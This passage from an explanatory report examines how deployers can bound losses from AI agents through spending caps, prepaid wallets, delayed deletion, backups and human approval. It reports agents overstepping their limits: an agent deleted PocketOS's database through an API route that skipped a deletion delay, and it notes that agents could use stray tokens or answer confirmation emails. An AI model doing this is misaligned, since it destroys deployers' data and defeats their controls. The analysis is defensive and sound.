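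The cap lifts automatically on the first of the month, so an agent stuck in a loop on 31 October could use up October's allowance and start on November's the next morning. If an employee lifts the cap to finish one urgent job, the cap won't trigger again that month unless someone raises the amount.

Google also warns that enforcement isn't instant and that customers pay for any overrun. It introduced caps for its Gemini models in March 2026, in Stephen and Babar's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (2026). PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* quotes the company as putting the delay at about ten minutes. The largest possible bill is then roughly

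limit + spending rate × delay

With an alert, the delay also includes the time until a person reads it and stops the agent. The table uses a limit of $1,000 and two spending rates from the runaway bills of 2026. Its figures are for an alert that arrives 24 hours late and is acted on at once.

| Spending rate | Cap with a ten-minute delay | Alert with a 24-hour delay |
|---|---|---|
| 270 dollars an hour (the hobbyist's servers) | 1,045 dollars | about 7,500 dollars |
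| 50,000 dollars an hour (the financial firm's requests) | about 9,300 dollars | about 1.2 million dollars |

AWS billing data can be 24 hours late, and Google's actual costs can take even longer to appear, so Google's caps use faster estimates. An alert that triggers an automatic shutdown of everything doesn't fully solve the problem of late data. Google's documentation, as quoted in *How to trigger GCP budget alerts on daily basis on real-time usage*, advises customers with limited funds to set their budget below the amount they have available.

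A product called a "budget" may not cap spending. A forum post, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes OpenAI's earlier description of a "monthly budget", under which requests "will continue to be processed without interruption" after spending passed the limit. OpenAI's *Spend limits* now describes a hard limit that blocks requests, and warns that using it can interrupt a live service. An interruption also causes losses for a deployer whose customers depend on the agent.

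A provider can also withdraw a limit. *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents* (Baker, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed its hard limits earlier in 2026 and restored them in July. Baker's employer sells software for tracking such spending, so it benefits from doubts about providers' own tools. But Baker is right that each provider can cap only what it bills, so a deployer that uses several providers has to add up their caps.

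### Prepaid wallets

With automatic refills, an agent no longer stops when its prepaid balance runs out, which removes the protection that makes prepaying seem safer than a monthly bill. Churchill (2026), in *The token wallet that refilled itself*, discusses the Maxio chief executive's self-refilling wallet, where the 1,000 dollars that looked like a limit was only the size of each payment. Churchill adds that even a firm limit applies equally to an agent doing useful work and one stuck in a loop, and recommends a separate check that stops an agent making no progress.

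Without refills, the balance is close to a true limit, but it can fall below zero when usage is recorded late. According to a forum reply in *Why can the Gemini API in batching go into a negative balance?*, Google's system recorded a large batch of requests up to ten minutes late, after the job had finished. OpenAI warns business customers that their balances may go slightly negative for a similar reason.

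### Delayed deletion and backups

When PocketOS lost its database, Railway already delayed deletions made on its website by 48 hours so that customers could undo them. The agent used an older route, a direct software request, which skipped the delay. Railway has since extended the delay to that route and to the backups.

A 48-hour window helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. If an agent deletes a volume on Friday evening at a firm that closes for the weekend, the window ends on Sunday evening, before anyone is back at work. The window wouldn't help the migration deployer if the mistake were found only at the annual audit. It also doesn't protect against an agent that overwrites good records with bad ones, because nothing has been deleted.

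A backup can cover these cases if it goes back far enough and the agent can't reach it. After the PocketOS incident, the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Developer's AI agent nukes live code and backups* advised keeping copies in more than one form, such as one in the cloud and one stored locally. The age of the copy determines how much work a deployer can lose. If re-entering a day's bookings costs 500 dollars, recovering from last night's copy would cost up to about 500 dollars, and recovering from a three-month-old copy would cost about 45,000 dollars.

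Backups also fail, as TV4 found. Suppose the small deployer in the migration example keeps a separate backup, but one restoration in 20 fails. One migration in 40,000 then causes an unrecoverable loss, and the yearly chance of ruin falls from 9.5 percent to about 0.5 percent. This assumes that restorations fail independently. If the backup program stopped working in March and nobody checked, every restoration since then would fail. The deployer can detect this only by running regular test restorations.

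### Human approval

Unlike a cap, requiring approval makes a bad action less likely but doesn't reduce the loss if one happens. If a reviewer caught half of the migration agent's bad deletions, the small deployer's yearly chance of ruin would fall from 9.5 to about 4.9 percent, but a missed deletion would still cost 100,000 dollars.

There is little direct evidence on how carefully people review agents' requests. The 97 percent approval rate among Claude Code users is ambiguous. Knight's emails are a clearer case of people ignoring useful information, though they were unread warnings, not requests for approval. The staff who received the emails had not been told to act on them, so laziness may not be the only reason they ignored them.

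The more requests a person has to review, the less attention each one gets. If an agent makes 1,000 tool calls a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each, the review takes more than eight hours. If only the 0.8 percent that look irreversible need approval, it takes four minutes. The software that picks out those calls then has to be accurate and check every call, including one the agent sends directly to a hosting company with a token from an unrelated file.

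Crane wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as typing the volume's name or answering a text message or email. But an agent can type a name, and one with access to the company's inbox can answer an email, so a text message to a person's phone is the better choice. For brokers, FINRA also recommends that staff record their reasons for releasing an order that a control has stopped, and that a supervisor review those reasons separately. A two-person firm can't easily do this, because the supervisor may be the person who started the agent.

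### When a cap counts

A deployer can count a limit as reducing its largest possible loss if software outside the agent enforces it before the action takes effect and the agent can't change it or bypass it with another credential. Someone should also have tested the limit by trying to exceed it, as FINRA advises brokers to do with their own blocks. The deployer then has to add any possible overrun beyond the limit and count every separate allowance in full. Alerts and approvals don't meet these conditions, but they may still be worth having because they reduce how often losses happen or how long they last.

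Suppose the small deployer has a loss budget of 20,000 dollars a quarter. It caps its AI bill at 2,000 dollars a month. The cap has a ten-minute delay, and the provider limits spending to 5,000 dollars an hour. The deployer's agent pays suppliers from a separate account. The agent can delete only records that have a tested backup, and software blocks each new deletion until a technician has checked the previous one.

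| | Stated limit for the quarter | Largest loss to count |
|---|---|---|
| AI charges | 6,000 dollars | 8,500 dollars |
| Payment account, no refills or credit | 5,000 dollars | 5,000 dollars |
| One bad deletion, repaired from backup | 5,000 dollars | 5,000 dollars |
| Total | 16,000 dollars | 18,500 dollars |

The total fits the budget only if the technician catches a bad deletion before allowing the next one. If the agent can also read a file containing an administrator's token for all 40 customers' records and their backups, the largest loss is over 4 million dollars. The deployer has to revoke that token before relying on any figure in the table.
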